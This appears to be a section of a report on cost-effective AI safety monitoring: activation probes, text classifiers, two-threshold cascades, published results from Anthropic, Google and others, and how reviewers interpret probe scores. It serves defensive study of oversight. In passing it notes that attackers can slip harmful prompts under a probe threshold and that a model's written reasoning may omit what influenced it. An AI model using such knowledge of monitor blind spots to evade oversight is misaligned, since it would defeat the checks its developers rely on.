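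In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways of detecting requests for biological weapons in users' prompts, and estimated how large a text classifier would have to be to match a probe. The table gives each cost as a share of the monitored model's cost. Anthropic replaced the starred values with illustrative ones to keep the model's design confidential.

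| Monitor | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1%* | Below a text classifier costing 0.6% |
| Exponential moving average probe | 0.1%* | Between text classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving average probe |
| Monitored model with its last layer retrained | 4.25%* | About the same as a text classifier costing 25% |

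The last method reuses the activations from all the earlier layers and recomputes only the final layer. A developer whose linear probe is too weak can therefore get much better results without running a separate large monitor.

### Costs that are easy to miss

Activations take far more space to store than text. A 2,000-token trace is about 10 kilobytes of text. At two bytes per number, its activations in the 46-layer model would take 16 megabytes for one layer and about 750 megabytes for all 46. For 3,000 training traces, that comes to 49 gigabytes for one layer and 2.3 terabytes for all of them. Kramár and colleagues save a single layer to disk, which lets them test many probe designs without rerunning Gemini. They note that Anthropic's 2026 probe uses many layers, so its developers recommend recomputing the activations during training.

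Training on long prompts took so many resources in the Gemini study because the activations did not fit into the processors' memory, and the researchers had to keep moving them in and out. A probe in use does not have this problem, because it can discard each token's activations after updating its score.

Labelled training data can cost more than the computing. The 2025 Anthropic study used about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful, which Claude models wrote by following a set of rules. Training data for misbehaviour in reasoning traces is harder to produce, because the monitored model has to generate the traces and someone has to check what it did. Even so, a few labelled examples can help. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on artificial conversations, and adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used improved the results.

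For each new model version, the developer has to run the labelled traces through the model again, retrain the probe and set a new threshold. Fitting the probe is quick, but testing it is slow. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat Anthropic's 2026 system. A text monitor also needs retesting when the monitored model changes, since the new model may write differently, but the developer can use the old monitor from the first day.

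Finally, the developer needs *access to the weights* of the monitored model. A surrogate probe avoids this requirement by reading a second model's activations, but it loses most of the compute saving because the second model has to process the entire transcript. This takes about as much compute as using the second model as a text monitor that returns a one-word verdict.

### How a cascade works

A cascade uses a cheap monitor for clear cases and an expensive one for the rest. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

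- If the score is t₁ or lower, the trace passes as harmless.
- If the score is between t₁ and t₂, the text monitor decides.
- If the score is t₂ or higher, the cascade flags the trace without consulting the text monitor.

The average cost is

cost per trace = probe cost + d × text monitor cost,

where d is the share of traces that the probe defers to the text monitor. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the cascade costs about d times as much as having the text monitor read everything. Deferring 5% of traces cuts the bill by a factor of 20. Making the probe even cheaper would save hardly anything more, but a better probe that defers fewer traces would.

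Anthropic's figures fit this formula closely. In an earlier cascade, both stages were text classifiers. The first used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of the second classifier alone. The replacement uses a probe as the first stage and passes on about 5.5%, which brings the total to 0.055. The formula predicts an eightfold saving, which is what Cunningham and colleagues report.

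To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every validation prompt to the language model. They sort the prompts by probe score and consider letting the probe decide the lowest-scoring ones, which it would pass, or the highest-scoring ones, which it would flag. Each prompt the probe takes over saves one call to the language model and changes the total error by

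probe's error on that prompt − language model's error on it.

They work inwards from both ends of the probe's score range, at each step choosing the side that adds the least error per language model call saved. This gives the lowest error for each budget. Skipping a call can even reduce error, because the language model is sometimes wrong about a prompt on which the probe is confident and right. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than either of its monitors.

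### What cascades have achieved

In the Gemini study, which tested for cyberattack requests in users' prompts, a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so this is good evidence that the cascade saves money without losing much accuracy, but weak evidence that it is more accurate. The researchers also chose the best cascade by its test error, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Flash worked better as the second stage than the larger Pro at every budget, even though the researchers did not count the cost of Pro's reasoning.

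The saving is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every prompt cost the same, the cascade would cost about 8% or 3% as much as Flash alone, rather than a fiftieth (2%). The prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average, or the figures may refer to different thresholds.

McKenzie and colleagues found a smaller saving when detecting high-stakes conversations. They sent the text monitor the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the text monitor, sending it 40% of conversations worked as well as sending it all of them. Combining a probe with a text monitor typically matched the text monitor alone while using a third to a half of the compute. The combinations did not beat the strongest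 monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but came close with much less compute.

Choosing cases near the median made sense in that test because half the conversations were high-stakes. It would work poorly for rare misbehaviour, since a trace with a median score would almost certainly be harmless. The text monitor would mostly check ordinary traces while more suspicious ones went unchecked. In that setting, a developer should instead send the text monitor the traces with scores near the alarm threshold.

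The 2025 Anthropic study used only one threshold. Prompts that scored below it passed as harmless, and the largest classifier checked the rest. With either the moving average probe or the retrained last layer as the first stage, this cut compute by more than a factor of 10 without a significant loss of performance. The researchers warn that an attacker who can get a harmful prompt to score below the threshold will bypass the second stage.

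Anthropic tested its later systems by paying people to attack them. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious breaches per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
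| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe used by far the least compute, but it refused slightly more real traffic than the cascade of two text classifiers. It had one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts, while the cascade had five in 569,000. The probe system's lower breach rate could easily be due to chance.

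For the exchanges that reach the text classifier, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the monitors' scores because the monitors tend to make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, even though the two text classifiers used more compute.

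### One bad trace in a thousand

Suppose the probe in a cascade checks 1,000,000 traces, of which 1,000 contain misbehaviour. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it flags 900 bad traces and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of these 10,890 flags are correct.

A text monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate then reads the traces the probe flagged. If the two monitors' errors are independent, it flags 810 bad traces and about 500 harmless ones. Precision rises to 62%, but recall falls to 81% because the probe missed 100 bad traces and the text monitor cleared another 90.

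The table compares this cascade with the alternatives. In the last row, the text monitor reads every trace but applies a stricter threshold to those the probe does not flag. At that threshold, the text monitor has 50% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| System | Bad traces caught | False alarms | Precision | Traces the text monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0 |
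| Text monitor alone | 900 | 49,950 | 2% | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade | 810 | 500 | 62% | 10,890 |
| Both on every trace, alarm if either flags it | 990 | 59,440 | 2% | 1,000,000 |
| Both on every trace, stricter text threshold where the probe finds nothing | 860 | 1,489 | 37% | 1,000,000 |

Of the systems that use the probe, only the last two in the table can catch a trace that the probe scores as harmless. The system in the final row catches 50 more bad traces than the cascade, but the text monitor reads 92 times as many traces and reviewers get almost 1,000 more false alarms. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm a missed case could do. Running both monitors on everything and requiring them to agree would be pointless, because it would catch the same 810 traces as the cascade while making the text monitor read every trace instead of only those the probe flags.

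Reviewers' time may cost more than the computing. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the cascade would need about 220 hours of review and the probe alone about 1,800. Reviewing every trace that either monitor flags would take about 10,000 hours.

In practice, the two monitors' errors are unlikely to be independent. A harmless trace in which the model discusses how someone might cheat could set off both. If the text monitor wrongly confirmed 20% of the harmless traces the probe flags, instead of 5%, the cascade would raise about 2,000 false alarms and its precision would drop to 29%. If the monitors tend to miss the same bad traces, the text monitor rejects fewer of the bad traces the probe caught, but running both monitors on every trace finds fewer of those the probe missed.

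Which monitor makes the final decision matters especially when the written reasoning omits the evidence. If the text monitor can overrule the probe, it will tend to clear the cases that only the probe could catch. The upper threshold t₂ prevents this for the highest-scoring traces, and a weighted score like Anthropic's reduces the problem for the others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends monitoring the answer, the chain of thought and the activations. The activations are meant to reveal cases where a hint influenced the model but neither the answer nor the chain of thought acknowledges it. This works only if the probe can raise an alarm when the text monitors find nothing.

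A cheaper compromise is to have the text monitor read a random sample of the traces the probe clears, as OpenAI does with 5% of its traffic. In the example, the text monitor would read another 49,000 traces, including only about five of the 100 bad ones the probe missed. This would catch very little misbehaviour, but the developer could use the sample to estimate how much the probe was missing.

### What a reviewer can check

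A reviewer needs a minute or two to check the passage that a CoT monitor quotes, even if the monitor's explanation is wrong. A probe's score is harder to check, and how much harder depends on the token scores.

An attention probe gives each token two numbers, one for how suspicious it is and one for how much weight the probe gives it. McKenzie and colleagues show how a reviewer can use these numbers to understand the probe's decisions. In a request about laundering money, both numbers were high for "money" and "launder", so the reason for the flag was clear. In another request, "jammer" had a high suspicion score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the conversation as low-stakes. A reviewer could identify that mistake by looking at both numbers.

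Token scores can also reveal false alarms. The same probe flagged a message from someone who had picked up a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". But these examples are single messages that a person can read in seconds. In a 10,000-token reasoning trace, the highest-scoring tokens may be ordinary words, because each activation also reflects everything that came before it.

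A developer can also combine the two monitors here by having the text monitor start at the probe's highest-scoring window and search for a sentence or command that explains the score. If it finds nothing, the reviewer still has to investigate by checking the actions against the logs, running hidden tests or repeating the task under changed conditions. The score alone would be weak evidence that the model intended to deceive anyone, but it may justify pausing the agent during the investigation, since the developer can undo a pause.

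### What developers have deployed

By late 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all described using probes in their products or safety systems. Google uses them in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment, but their published error rates come from test sets.

Anthropic ran its cascade of a probe and a text classifier on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, as a trial alongside the existing safeguards. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the cascade added about 1% to computation. This agrees with the table of attack results, where the cascade uses 3.5% as much computation as the earlier classifiers. Those added 23.7%, so the cascade would add about 0.8%.

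Later Claude models use probes against cyber misuse. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor three categories of cyber activity, including prohibited uses. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a probe for Claude Opus 5 screens activations on all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. The safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, which is more often useful for attacks.

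These Google and Anthropic systems are mainly meant to catch users who misuse a model. OpenAI's combination of probes and a language model monitors what agents do, so it is closer to the subject of reasoning traces. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that cost is a likely reason developers had not applied powerful text monitors to earlier agents, but say they cannot be sure.
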